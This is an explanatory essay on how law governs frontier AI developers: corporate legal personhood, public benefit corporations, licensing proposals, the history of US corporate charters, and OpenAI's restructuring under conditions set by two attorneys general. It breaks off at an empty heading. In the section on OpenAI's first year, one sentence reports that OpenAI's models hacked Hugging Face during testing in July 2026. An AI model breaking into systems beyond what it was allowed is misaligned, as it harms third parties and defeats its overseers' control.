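# The legal status, licensing and liability of AI developers, and how far each makes them answerable for safety

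## What legal status an AI developer has, and how public control attaches to it

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). In law they are ordinary business entities, and none of them needed a government's permission to start training models. Public bodies instead exert control through laws that make developers publish safety information, agreements negotiated with state officials, lawsuits after someone is harmed, and occasionally direct orders. People disagree about whether this is enough. Some want frontier developers to hold a licence, as the operators of nuclear reactors do, while others think licensing would slow useful work for little gain in safety.

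### The company as a legal person

A legal person is an entity, such as a corporation, that can own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. OpenAI and Anthropic are both formed under Delaware law, as are 67.7% of Fortune 500 companies, according to the State of Delaware's *Facts and Myths*. The Delaware Code's *Powers* gives every corporation these capacities and lets it exist indefinitely unless its founders set a limit. So when OpenAI rents computers, the corporation owes the rent, not its chief executive. When a family sues over a chatbot, the corporation can be the defendant even if every engineer who worked on the model has left. Under the Delaware Code's *Suits Against Corporations, Directors, Officers or Stockholders*, the family can begin by handing the papers to a director, an officer or the company's registered agent in the state.

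Such a person is easy to create. Under the Delaware Code's *Formation*, anyone, living anywhere, may form a corporation for any lawful purpose by filing a charter with the state, and the corporation exists from the date of filing. Until the nineteenth century, legislatures mostly granted charters one at a time. The charter is the company's founding document and sets out its purposes and powers. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 102* explains that Delaware calls it the certificate of incorporation, while other states call it "articles". It must state a purpose, but "any lawful act or activity" is enough. The "OpenAI Charter" is a published statement of principles, not a corporate charter. According to a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Department of Justice (2025), those principles guide how the company carries out its mission.

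Delaware's incorporation law restricts a few activities. A Delaware corporation cannot award degrees, even honorary ones, until the state's Department of Education has approved its charter, and one formed under the general corporation law cannot take bank deposits at all. The statute has no comparable clause for training an AI model.

The charter also gives the state a weak power to act against a corporation after it is formed. The Attorney General can ask a court to stop a corporation from doing business its charter does not authorise, but a charter that allows any lawful activity gives few grounds for this. A court can also revoke a charter for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of corporate powers, under the Delaware Code's *Revocation or forfeiture of charter; proceedings* (2023). Open Casebook's *Corporate Death Penalty* (2024) describes revocation as a rare remedy for severe and continual crimes.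 Delaware used it in 2018 against Backpage.com, a site that had repeatedly advertised prostitution and child exploitation. A developer whose safety work is careless but lawful is unlikely to lose its charter this way.

Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they invested but do not owe the corporation's debts. Delaware makes an exception for stockholders who are liable for their own conduct. If a model causes $50 billion of damage and its developer has $20 billion in assets, the shares become worthless, the victims or the taxpayer bear the other $30 billion, and the investors keep their other assets. The same rule protects the owners of any corporation, but it matters more for a business in which one accident could cost more than the whole company is worth.

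A Delaware corporation's charter may free its directors from paying damages to the corporation or its stockholders for careless decisions, though not for disloyalty, bad faith or knowing violations of law. This protection does not limit what an injured person outside the company can claim.

### Whom the directors serve

Google belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary corporation. Directors of such companies have traditionally had a duty to maximise stockholder value, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013), and stockholders can sue them for breaching their duties. Directors may still spend heavily on safety, and can usually justify it as good for the business. But a member of the public who thinks they spend too little cannot sue them for breaching duties owed to stockholders.

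A nonprofit corporation has no stockholders. Its directors serve a mission, and the people meant to benefit may be too many to sue, or even to name, so Delaware makes its Attorney General their representative. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) therefore describes the beneficiaries as "all of humanity". The Attorney General used this authority to represent them when OpenAI wanted to restructure, reviewing the plan for a year and attaching conditions.

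The public benefit corporation (PBC) falls between these two. It is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit, and its directors must balance that benefit against the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of the people the company affects. Anthropic used its full legal name, "Anthropic, PBC", when it announced draft papers for a share listing in June 2026. OpenAI's business is now a PBC too, and the original nonprofit controls it.

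OpenAI's *Our structure* says that a public benefit corporation (PBC), "unlike a conventional corporation", must advance its mission and consider all stakeholders. This is accurate but flattering, because directors can consider an interest without putting it first. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue over how directors balance these interests. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's original plan, objected that a PBC's directors have no primary duty to the charitable mission unless the charter gives them one. The public also sees less of a PBC than of a nonprofit because, as the programmer Willison (2026) observes, a PBC doesn't have to make the yearly public filings that a nonprofit must make to the US tax authority.

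All of this concerns the company's priorities. A person whom a product injures can sue the corporation whichever form it has.

### What a state can license

A licence is official permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful, and an authority can refuse, suspend or revoke it, or attach conditions to it. Registration only requires notifying the authority, as in forming a Delaware corporation. It works as a licence only where the authority can reject the filing. A government that wants more control over AI has to decide what to license or register, and the candidates are the developer, the model, the use and the auditor.

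Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework in 2023 that would have licensed the developer. *Certified Safe* (2024) reports that a company would have had to maintain risk management, testing before deployment and incident reporting to keep its licence, and that regulators could have audited applicants. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate at about the same time that OpenAI supported licensing requirements.

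The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a national registry for AI models in 2023, with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. Under the scheme described in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026), a developer would tell the registry, in confidence, how large its most advanced model is, what data went into it, which tests it has run and what risks it knows of. The model would not have to meet any standard, but commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered one. The government could therefore take a dangerous model off the market by suspending its registration, which gives registration much of the force of a licence.

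Medical devices are an example of regulating the use of AI. Manufacturers must register their devices, including those that contain AI, with the US Food and Drug Administration, but this duty applies to the device, not to any general-purpose model a developer may have supplied for it.

A House discussion draft of June 2026 would require large AI developers to hire licensed independent auditors every six months, but the developers would not need a licence themselves, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

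Whether the law regulates AI models or the companies that develop them has practical consequences. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) illustrates them with SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below that threshold but beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. This was partly because the o1 models gain ability from computation done while answering, which a count of training operations leaves out. Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore regulate companies, for instance any whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds a set amount.

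The case against the training threshold is strong, but a spending threshold might miss a small firm that builds something dangerous cheaply. In the veto message quoted in *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, the governor warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 purportedly cost $6 million to train, but CSIS reports that the experiments leading up to it seem to have cost far more. A test of total spending might therefore catch a developer that a test of a single model's cost would miss.

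### Control before the event and after it

Some controls apply before a developer acts. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers three points at which an agency could require a developer to get approval: the start of training, the release of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and the opening of access to customers. It borrows from aircraft certification, the staged approval of drugs, and nuclear power, where building a reactor and running it require separate permits.

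The distinction between building and running also applies to AI licences. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues point out that a licence to deploy would not cover a model that a company uses to develop other things but never releases widely. A licence to develop could cover such a model, and could require a risk assessment before each new training run and protection against theft.

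To exercise public control over AI developers, an authority needs the legal power to refuse, enough information to judge, and a standard to judge by. Getting enough information is difficult. Hadfield notes that a regulator can buy a car and take it apart, whereas developers build frontier models behind trade secrecy and nobody fully understands why the models behave as they do. The government can see more now than when she first proposed a registry. CSIS lists five developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI) with voluntary agreements to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office, test models before release.

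The lack of an agreed standard may be the harder problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan stress that experts still dispute which properties of a model are dangerous and how to measure them, and they conclude that early regulation should mainly gather evidence. An official who can refuse a licence but has no agreed test is likely to refuse arbitrarily or not at all. Anderljung and colleagues, who took licensing seriously, thought it justified only for the highest-risk activities and potentially excessive for the systems of 2023. The second judgement is now out of date, since by April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own.

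Other controls apply after something has gone wrong. A regulator can fine a company for breaking a rule, and a court can award damages to the injured or issue an injunction, an order to stop. Officials then don't have to predict which model will do harm. The developer, who knows the model best, decides how careful to be, knowing it may have to pay a fine or damages. But the system works only if someone has broken a duty, a claimant has the right to sue, and the breach can be proved. Damages also require proof that the breach caused the harm, and a defendant who can pay.

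The last condition fails when the harm exceeds the developer's assets, because the company cannot pay more than it has. With the earlier figures of $50 billion in harm and $20 billion in assets, a 1% chance of an accident gives society an expected loss of $500 million, but the company an expected loss of at most $200 million. A $300 million precaution that removed the risk would therefore benefit society on average but lose the company money. Lawyers call a company in this position judgment-proof. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats this as one of the distortions that insurers might correct, and discusses whether it will affect frontier developers. Even a solvent defendant cannot undo a death by paying for it. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) favours a larger role for liability but accepts that regulation is needed beside it.

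Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, says no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to adequately address the risks. That claim is too broad if it includes general negligence law, which can hold a company to reasonable care, but courts usually apply that law only after somebody has been hurt.

### Four questions to ask of any regime

An AI developer's operating status depends on four things: who must give permission before it acts, who can see inside the company and its models, who pays for harm, and who can stop the activity once it is under way. The fewer duties the developer has in these areas, the freer its status. Its duties in one area can change without changing those in another. For example, when a nonprofit becomes an ordinary company, the conversion changes who can see inside it and who can object, but not what it owes the victims of an accident.

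A legal status with less public control also doesn't prove that a company behaves worse, since the company may do more than the law requires. But ARI says that over two years all three leading developers weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises, and that no outside rule prevented them.

As of December 2026, no US statute in force requires a licence to train a frontier model, and Hadfield found no AI-specific registration regime. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make the largest developers publish safety frameworks, which are their own policies on dangerous capabilities. Illinois also requires outside audits. None of the three laws contains the shutdown provision that SB 1047 had. Federal officials have still intervened. On 12 June an export directive cut off non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, and by August, according to ARI's *Responsible Innovation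 at the Frontier*, the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Congress has not yet supplied any criteria. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that Senate negotiators want the federal government to have the power to block unsafe models. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that no part of the main AI package had reached the House floor by mid-September. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a report that one sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, the House bill on catastrophic risk, was still rewriting it in November.

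## How corporate charters became free to all, and what replaced public control

Around 1800, Americans who wanted to form a corporation usually needed a legislature to pass an act creating that particular corporation. The legislature could refuse or attach conditions, so incorporation worked much like a licence. Over the next hundred years, the states gave up most of that control. People still dispute how much the public lost as a result, and the arguments resemble those about AI developers today.

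### One act for one company

In 1785 Massachusetts chartered a company called the Proprietors of the Charles River Bridge. It could build a bridge between Boston and Charlestown and collect tolls for forty years. In return it had to pay Harvard College £200 a year to compensate for lost income from a ferry on the same route. After forty years the state would own the bridge.

Charters like this were hard to get. In *Dissent of Justice Louis Brandeis* (1933), the US Supreme Court justice recounts that legislatures commonly refused to incorporate businesses long after they had begun to incorporate churches, schools and charities freely. People feared monopoly, the power of capital over labour, and the wealth a corporation could accumulate by existing indefinitely. Legislatures granted a business a charter only when the community seemed unable to get some specific benefit without one.

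In 1819 the U.S. Supreme Court limited states' power to change a corporation's charter after it was granted. Dartmouth College's royal charter of 1769 put twelve trustees in charge and let them choose their own successors, according to *What Was the Dartmouth College Case Really About* (2021). The trustees allied themselves with the Federalist Party. Gillman, Graber and Whittington's *Trustees of Dartmouth College v. Woodward, 17 U.S. 518 (1819)* explains that the party's Jeffersonian opponents, after winning New Hampshire's elections in 1816, passed a law creating a new board of overseers appointed by the governor. The old trustees sued and won. In *Trustees of Dartmouth College v. Woodward*, the Court treated the charter as a contract, and the Constitution forbids states to pass laws impairing contracts. New Hampshire therefore could not alter the charter in any important respect without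 the corporation's consent.

The case concerned a small college, but the historian Leonard Levy stresses in *Dartmouth College v. Woodward 4 Wheaton 518 (1819)* that the Court extended the protection to all private corporations and has never overruled the doctrine.

On its own, the ruling would have let a state set conditions on a corporation only once, when it granted the charter. But Justice Joseph Story wrote in a concurring opinion that a legislature could reserve a power to amend the charter in the charter itself, as Cotter notes in *Trustees of Dartmouth College v. Woodward (1819)*. States began doing so, first in individual charters and later in general statutes and constitutions. Delaware's corporation law has such a clause today, which makes the statute and all later amendments part of every company's charter. Delaware could therefore place a new duty on OpenAI and Anthropic by amending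 the statute, without either company's consent. The main restraint on Delaware is that either company could reincorporate in another state.

### Charters for anyone who files

New York passed a general incorporation act for manufacturers in 1811. Five or more people who wanted to make certain goods, such as textiles or glass, could form a corporation by filing a certificate, without a vote of the legislature. The company could last twenty years and raise at most $100,000 in capital.

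Other states followed with general laws, which remained strict for decades. According to Brandeis, permission to incorporate for any lawful purpose was not common until 1875. Before then a corporation generally lasted twenty, thirty or fifty years. States also restricted how much it could borrow, required most or all of its founders or directors to live in the state, and didn't let it own shares in other corporations. New York capped the capital of business corporations at $2 million until 1881 and at $5 million until 1890.

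Vermont kept some official discretion over large companies. From 1911, according to the full opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Louis K. Liggett Co. v. Lee* (1933), a company there could not have more than $10 million in capital if a judge of the state's highest court thought this would tend to create a monopoly. A small company could simply file, while a very large one faced something closer to a licence. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal similarly singles out large companies, since it would regulate only AI companies that spend above a set amount.

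### New Jersey, then Delaware

A state could enforce these limits only on the companies it chartered. New Jersey began loosening its law in the late 1880s, and by 1893 it let corporations own shares in other corporations without conditions. That made possible the holding company, a corporation whose business is to own and control others. New Jersey also let its corporations do all their business elsewhere, so a New York firm could stay in New York, pay its fees to New Jersey and follow New Jersey's rules.

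New York tried to keep up with New Jersey. It removed its cap on corporate capital in 1890, and in 1892 its governor approved a special charter for General Electric, modelled on the New Jersey act, because the company would otherwise have gone to New Jersey. New York loosened its general law again later that year but still lost business. Brandeis reports that 1,336 corporations, with combined authorised capital of over $2 billion, formed in New Jersey in the first seven months of 1899. By 1904 the country's seven largest trusts, or industrial combinations, all held New Jersey charters.

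Delaware copied much of New Jersey's approach in its general corporation law of 1899. New Jersey reversed course in 1913, when Governor Woodrow Wilson, about to become president, signed seven acts against monopolies and holding companies. Companies began to choose Delaware instead. New Jersey had repealed most of the restrictions by 1920, but it did not regain its lead, which Delaware still holds.

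When New Jersey tightened its corporate charters, companies incorporated elsewhere. A state that tried to control AI developers through its incorporation law could lose them in the same way. A law that applies to everyone who sells a product within a state is harder to avoid, because a company has to give up its customers there to escape it.

### What Ohio got from suing Standard Oil

States kept one other power over charters. A state can bring an action called *quo warranto*, Latin for "by what authority", to make a corporation justify its use of corporate powers. If the corporation loses, a court can take away its charter or only the power it misused. Ohio brought the best-known such case against Standard Oil of Ohio, part of John D. Rockefeller's oil business.

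The Ohio Supreme Court's *State v. Standard Oil Co*, decided in March 1892, sets out how the trust worked. The company's owners transferred 34,993 of its 35,000 shares to nine trustees in exchange for trust certificates. The directors kept the other seven. The trustees, who also held shares in other oil companies, voted the transferred shares, so they could pick the Ohio company's directors, or appoint themselves, and run it for the benefit of a trust based in New York.

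Standard Oil argued that the corporation had done nothing, because its stockholders had signed the trust agreement as individuals and a corporation is a separate legal person from its stockholders. The court rejected this, calling the separate person a useful fiction that judges may disregard when someone uses it to defeat its purpose. All the stockholders, including every officer and director, had signed the agreement that handed over control of the company, and the court treated their act as the company's own. It also refused to excuse the trust on the ground that it had made oil cheaper, because monopolies don't usually lower prices and nothing obliged this one to keep them low.

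Ohio won on the merits but could not revoke the company's charter, because a state statute gave it only five years to seek forfeiture. The trust agreements dated from 1882, and the state pleaded that it had not learned of them until late 1889. The court held that the five years ran even if the state did not know about the agreements. The state had the power to stop the company but could not see what it was doing, and by the time it found out, it had lost the stronger remedy. A twenty-year limit applied to the misuse of a particular power, so the court ordered the company to stop performing the agreements, which meant it could no longer pay dividends to the trustees or let them vote the shares.

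Political pressure nearly prevented even this. The Observatory's *The Breaking Up of the Trust*, a chapter by the journalist Ida Tarbell, tells how the Republican politician Marcus Hanna and others tried to persuade Ohio's attorney general, David Watson, to drop the suit. Tarbell rightly calls what followed an "apparent dissolution", since in 1899 the businesses regrouped under Standard Oil of New Jersey, a type of holding company that New Jersey law allowed. The group lasted until 1911, when the US Supreme Court broke it up under the Sherman Act, the federal antitrust law of 1890.

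Ohio's suit forced the owners to change the business's structure. But it could affect only an Ohio charter, while the federal statute applied to the whole business, wherever its parts were incorporated. Modern attorneys general have achieved more with OpenAI, largely because it began as a charity.

### Did control disappear or move?

In a case about Florida's licence fees for shops, Brandeis argued that competition between states had destroyed something valuable. The yearly fees, imposed in 1931, ran from $5 for an owner's only shop to $50 for each shop beyond the seventy-fifth. The Court upheld fees that rose with the number of shops but struck down the higher rates for chains operating in more than one county. Brandeis would have upheld both. He reasoned that the plaintiffs were all corporations, and that a state that can refuse the privilege of doing local business in corporate form can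 also charge what it likes for granting it.

He used the history of charters to show that Americans had once taken this view for granted. He argued that the leading industrial states had removed their limits because they thought it futile to keep them while companies could incorporate elsewhere, not because they had decided the limits were bad. He called the competition between states a race "not of diligence but of laxity." According to the figures he cited, 200 corporations directly controlled about a quarter of the national wealth by 1933, and a few hundred people dominated those corporations.

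Brandeis's account of why states dropped the limits is convincing. The dates fit, and officials gave the same explanation at the time. Massachusetts, for instance, revised its law in 1903 in response to companies incorporating elsewhere, to the state's detriment. His account of the consequences is weaker, because railways and mass production would have favoured very large companies under almost any corporation law. He was also writing to defend a tax on chain stores, so he had little reason to dwell on the old system's drawbacks.

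If each company needs its own act of the legislature, legislators have something to sell to every founder, and existing companies have a reason to pay them to turn rivals away. Brandeis conceded that states adopted general incorporation laws partly to avoid the "scandals and favoritism" of special charters. In Pennsylvania, a series of special charters for holding companies caused such a scandal that the state amended its constitution to forbid all special charters. Officials who license AI developers would face some of the same temptations, particularly if they had no published standard for refusing an applicant.

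Public control also moved into laws outside the charter. Congress began regulating railways in 1887, passed the Sherman Act in 1890 and regulated food and drugs in 1906. A railway could not avoid the 1887 law by incorporating in New Jersey.

This reply seems the better one on safety. The old general laws mainly limited a company's size, purposes, lifespan and debts. A textile mill with $90,000 in capital could comply with all of those limits and still maim its workers. Removing them therefore reduced control over safety less than Brandeis's history might suggest. But the replacement laws came one industry at a time, often after years of harm, and the most effective ones needed Congress to act. Frontier AI developers can incorporate just as freely, and so far they face little of the outside regulation that railways and drug makers came to face.

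### Federal charters

Congress can stop companies from choosing which state charters them by chartering them itself. It did something close to this with banks in 1863. A new official, the Comptroller of the Currency, could grant or refuse national charters, send examiners into national banks and appoint receivers for failing ones. Congress then drove state banks' notes out of circulation with a prohibitive tax, which Brandeis cites as proof that governments may tax a kind of business to discourage it. State banks survived by taking deposits. A bank can still choose between a state and a national charter, but it normally cannot open without one.

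Presidents and legislators have tried to extend federal charters to large companies generally. President William Howard Taft asked Congress for a federal incorporation law in 1910 but did not get one. Senator Elizabeth Warren revived the idea in 2018. Her Senate office's *Warren Introduces Accountable Capitalism Act* (2018) presented her bill as a return to a time when companies served workers and communities as well as shareholders. The bill died in committee, according to LegiScan's *Accountable Capitalism Act* (2018). Warren introduced it again in December 2024, weeks before that Congress ended.

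Under the U.S. Senate's *Accountable Capitalism Act* (2024), any company with more than $1 billion in yearly receipts would need a charter from a new office in the Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic both take in far more than that. Directors of a chartered company would have to balance interests much as directors of a public benefit corporation do, and employees would elect at least two-fifths of the board. A company that broke the board election rule for 180 days would owe up to $100,000 a day, and the office could revoke its charter. Losing the charter is the greater threat, because the fine would be at most $36.5 million a year, which a large developer could easily pay.

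The bill would add less to public control over AI than its federal charter suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic are already public benefit corporations, and under the bill, as in Delaware, members of the public could not sue over how directors balance shareholders' interests against the public's. The main change would be employee directors, who might raise safety concerns that outside investors miss, though staff who own shares also gain when a model is released on time.

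In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed public ownership instead. Fortune (2026) describes a one-time 50% tax on the stock of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which the companies would pay in shares to a public fund. The fund would hold voting rights and board seats, and would eventually pay citizens. Under special charters, the public had less say than this inside most companies. The plan would also give the government a financial interest in the companies it has to restrain.

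The clearest proposal for AI charters comes from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. In *A Federalist Approach to AI Policy*, Hodges and Cochrane (2025) suggest that Congress let both the states and the federal government issue charters for AI models or products. A developer that met the issuer's conditions on matters such as transparency, child safety and data handling would receive some protection from civil liability. If xAI chartered its Grok model in Texas, for example, California could not impose conflicting rules on the issues the charter covered.

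Their model is the competition between states for incorporations, but they want minimum federal protections to prevent "a race to the bottom". Almost everything depends on how demanding those minimums are. New Jersey and Delaware competed over rules for a company's internal affairs, whereas these charters would also cover what the company owes to people outside it. Unlike a bank, which must hold one charter or the other, a developer could decline both and continue under ordinary state law. It would presumably seek a charter only when the protection from lawsuits outweighed the burden of the conditions.

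## OpenAI: from charity to public benefit corporation under state conditions

Because OpenAI began as a charity, it had to ask state officials to accept its legal form, which most AI companies have never had to do. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware let it reorganise its business as a public benefit corporation (PBC), but only after it accepted conditions that an ordinary company would not have faced. These conditions cover who controls the company and who can stop it from releasing a model.

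### From nonprofit to PBC

OpenAI's founders set it up in Delaware in 2015 as a nonprofit research organisation. One of them, Elon Musk, contributed $38 million. According to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, Musk asked for control of OpenAI in early 2018, suggesting that it either become part of Tesla or create a for-profit arm with Musk as majority owner. The other founders refused, and Musk left the board that year.

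In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary's management, and investors' profits were capped, with any excess going to the nonprofit. For example, an investor who put in $10 million under a cap of twenty times could receive at most $200 million. OpenAI also promised that the nonprofit would govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell it.

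In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end nonprofit control. A public benefit corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would become a minority shareholder and fund work in areas such as health care and education. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had already opened a review in October 2024, when news of the plan came out. After Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed the company, it announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. OpenAI completed the revised restructuring, which it calls a recapitalization, on 28 October 2025.

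The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the business, a stake then worth about $130 billion. It also received a warrant entitling it to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within fifteen years. In exchange, it gave up its claim to profits above the now-abolished caps. Investors liked the result. Ebrahim (2026), who studies nonprofits at Tufts University, points out that the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank finalised a $41 billion investment two months later.

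The table condenses a comparison from Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| What the nonprofit controls | Management of the business | Only a minority shareholder's votes | Appointment of directors, and approval of safety and security decisions |
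| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No, apart from the powers above |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9% to 19% | 26%, plus the warrant |
| What attorneys general can oversee | The business, through the nonprofit | Almost nothing in the business | The nonprofit's remaining powers and the signed conditions |

### Why two attorneys general had a say

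A charity must use its assets for its stated purpose, and state attorneys general enforce that duty because a charity has no shareholders to do so. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, so the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had a say in its restructuring.

OpenAI was chartered in Delaware, but California also had a say in the deal. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) cites the state's charity supervision act as the basis for the deal. Under that act, the attorney general protects charitable assets held by any nonprofit that does business in California, including one formed elsewhere. Companies had escaped the old corporate charters by registering in another state, but OpenAI could not have avoided Bonta that way. It would have had to move its business and assets out of California.

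Each official agreed not to object to the restructuring, without issuing a permit. An objection would presumably have led to a lawsuit that could have delayed billions of dollars of investment. In practice, this worked like a licence for a single transaction, since each could withhold agreement or attach conditions. The officials also had to check that the nonprofit was getting a fair price, and the Delaware Department of Justice hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to help.

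The attorneys general could bargain over safety because OpenAI's charitable mission includes it, although charity law doesn't specify how safe an AI model should be. Delaware describes the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, "including through the safe development and distribution of such technology". The attorneys general would have had much less basis for bargaining over safety with a charity that had the same technology but a mission to advance computer science.

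### What OpenAI agreed to

Campaigners count 20 concessions in the California memorandum, and Delaware obtained most of them too. Some have little to do with safety, such as OpenAI's promise to keep its headquarters in California. The most relevant here concern the directors, a safety committee and what information the state can see.

Unlike the directors of an ordinary PBC, who balance competing interests, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. If a model turned out to be good at helping people make biological weapons, and delaying it for repairs would cost $2 billion in sales, the directors would have to ignore the lost sales. They could still release the model if they thought its benefits to humanity outweighed the danger, because the mission is broad enough to allow that argument. They also have some room to decide what counts as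 a safety issue. OpenAI had not published its interpretation by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), the same campaign's review of the first year under the conditions.

The Foundation holds a special class of shares that gives it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, as well as the power to remove them. Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carried one vote and the Foundation voted its original 26% against a removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support the removal. This protection is strong, but it weakens as new investors dilute the Foundation's stake.

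The Safety and Security Committee has the power to stop a release, even one that the company's own risk thresholds would allow. OpenAI formed the committee in May 2024, and it could already delay a release until safety concerns were resolved, according to a statement by OpenAI (2025). The conditions therefore mostly preserved an existing power. They require the committee to remain part of the nonprofit and the PBC to give it a contractual right of approval. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC's board but can attend all its meetings and see the information its directors receive.

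The other promises give outsiders more information:

- The PBC must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.
- Its senior staff must be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year.
- The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or of the PBC's mission, and the state can hire experts to review the change at the nonprofit's expense.

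OpenAI also had a year to ensure that at least one nonprofit director besides Kolter did not sit on the PBC's board.

These terms are weaker than a regulator's powers. An attorney general gets three weeks' notice of a proposed change but cannot veto it, so one who objects has that time to persuade OpenAI or go to court. The memorandum sets no fines, sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and leaves the nonprofit's board free to give up the special shares. Above all, the agreement gives no official the power to order OpenAI to halt a release. The committee has that power, and if commercial reasons keep it from acting, an attorney general can accuse the nonprofit's directors of breaching their duties.

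### The first year

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Kolter said that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more data had held up other releases, and that nobody had pushed back. This is real evidence of control, although Not For Private Gain could not establish when or why the committee had acted. The testimony would fit a three-day delay to finish paperwork as well as a three-month delay to repair a dangerous flaw.

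In autumn 2026 OpenAI also dropped plans to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it did not meet the company's safety standards, according to *Przychód OpenAI o niemal 20 mld dolarów mniejszy, niż oczekiwano* in the Polish newspaper Parkiet. It is unclear whether the committee or management made that decision.

The committee's power over releases does less to prevent accidents during testing, such as the one in July 2026 in which OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Its remit also covers how OpenAI develops models, so the committee could have examined the testing arrangements beforehand. Nobody outside the company knows whether it did, or whether staff had told it about earlier warning signs. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee the investigation.

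#### Who sits on the boards

On 9 September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, to its board but not to the PBC's. This met the condition that a second director serve on the nonprofit's board alone. An earlier review by Not For Private Gain had counted Kolter as the only such director and listed the promise of another as unfulfilled. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page from October 2026, criticises the appointment as last-minute, though it came about seven weeks before the deadline.

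The same campaigners have a better point about the other nine of the Foundation's eleven directors, who all sit on both boards. To remove a PBC director, Kolter and Christiano would need four more votes for a majority, all from that director's fellow board members. Two of the nine, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards in July 2026 and run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties, but outside lawyers and the PBC's own compliance chief provide it.

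#### Who does the committee's work

The committee's members are part-time directors overseeing a company that trains some of the world's most capable models. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them, although it had hired people to run its grant programmes. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The OpenAI Foundation's website also presents its work mainly as grant programmes.

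The memorandum requires the PBC to supply, free of charge, whatever people and resources the nonprofit reasonably requests, and the nonprofit's board has the final say if the two disagree. *OpenAI Report Card* treats the lack of staff as a likely breach because it mistakenly says the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff the committee properly. The committee could have staff if the board asked for them, so if it has none, the most likely reason is that the board, made up mostly of PBC directors, has not asked.

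Lack of money is an unlikely explanation. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's latest tax filing, which puts its assets at $167 billion at the end of 2025. The Foundation gave away about $41 million that year. But almost all of its assets are OpenAI shares and rights to more of them. If halting a release cut the value of OpenAI by 5%, the Foundation would lose about $7 billion on its $140 billion of equity alone. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant adds to this financial pressure, because it pays out only if the company grows tenfold by a deadline.

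#### The missing report

The annual report was supposed to let the public judge these things. The first was due by late October 2026, counting from the restructuring. OpenAI had not published one when Not For Private Gain released its review in September, and does not appear to have done so by early December. The memorandum sets no date beyond "at least annually", so the company might dispute when the report was due. The attorneys general may know much more from their regular meetings with OpenAI, but neither side has published anything about those meetings.

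### What Musk's lawsuit decided

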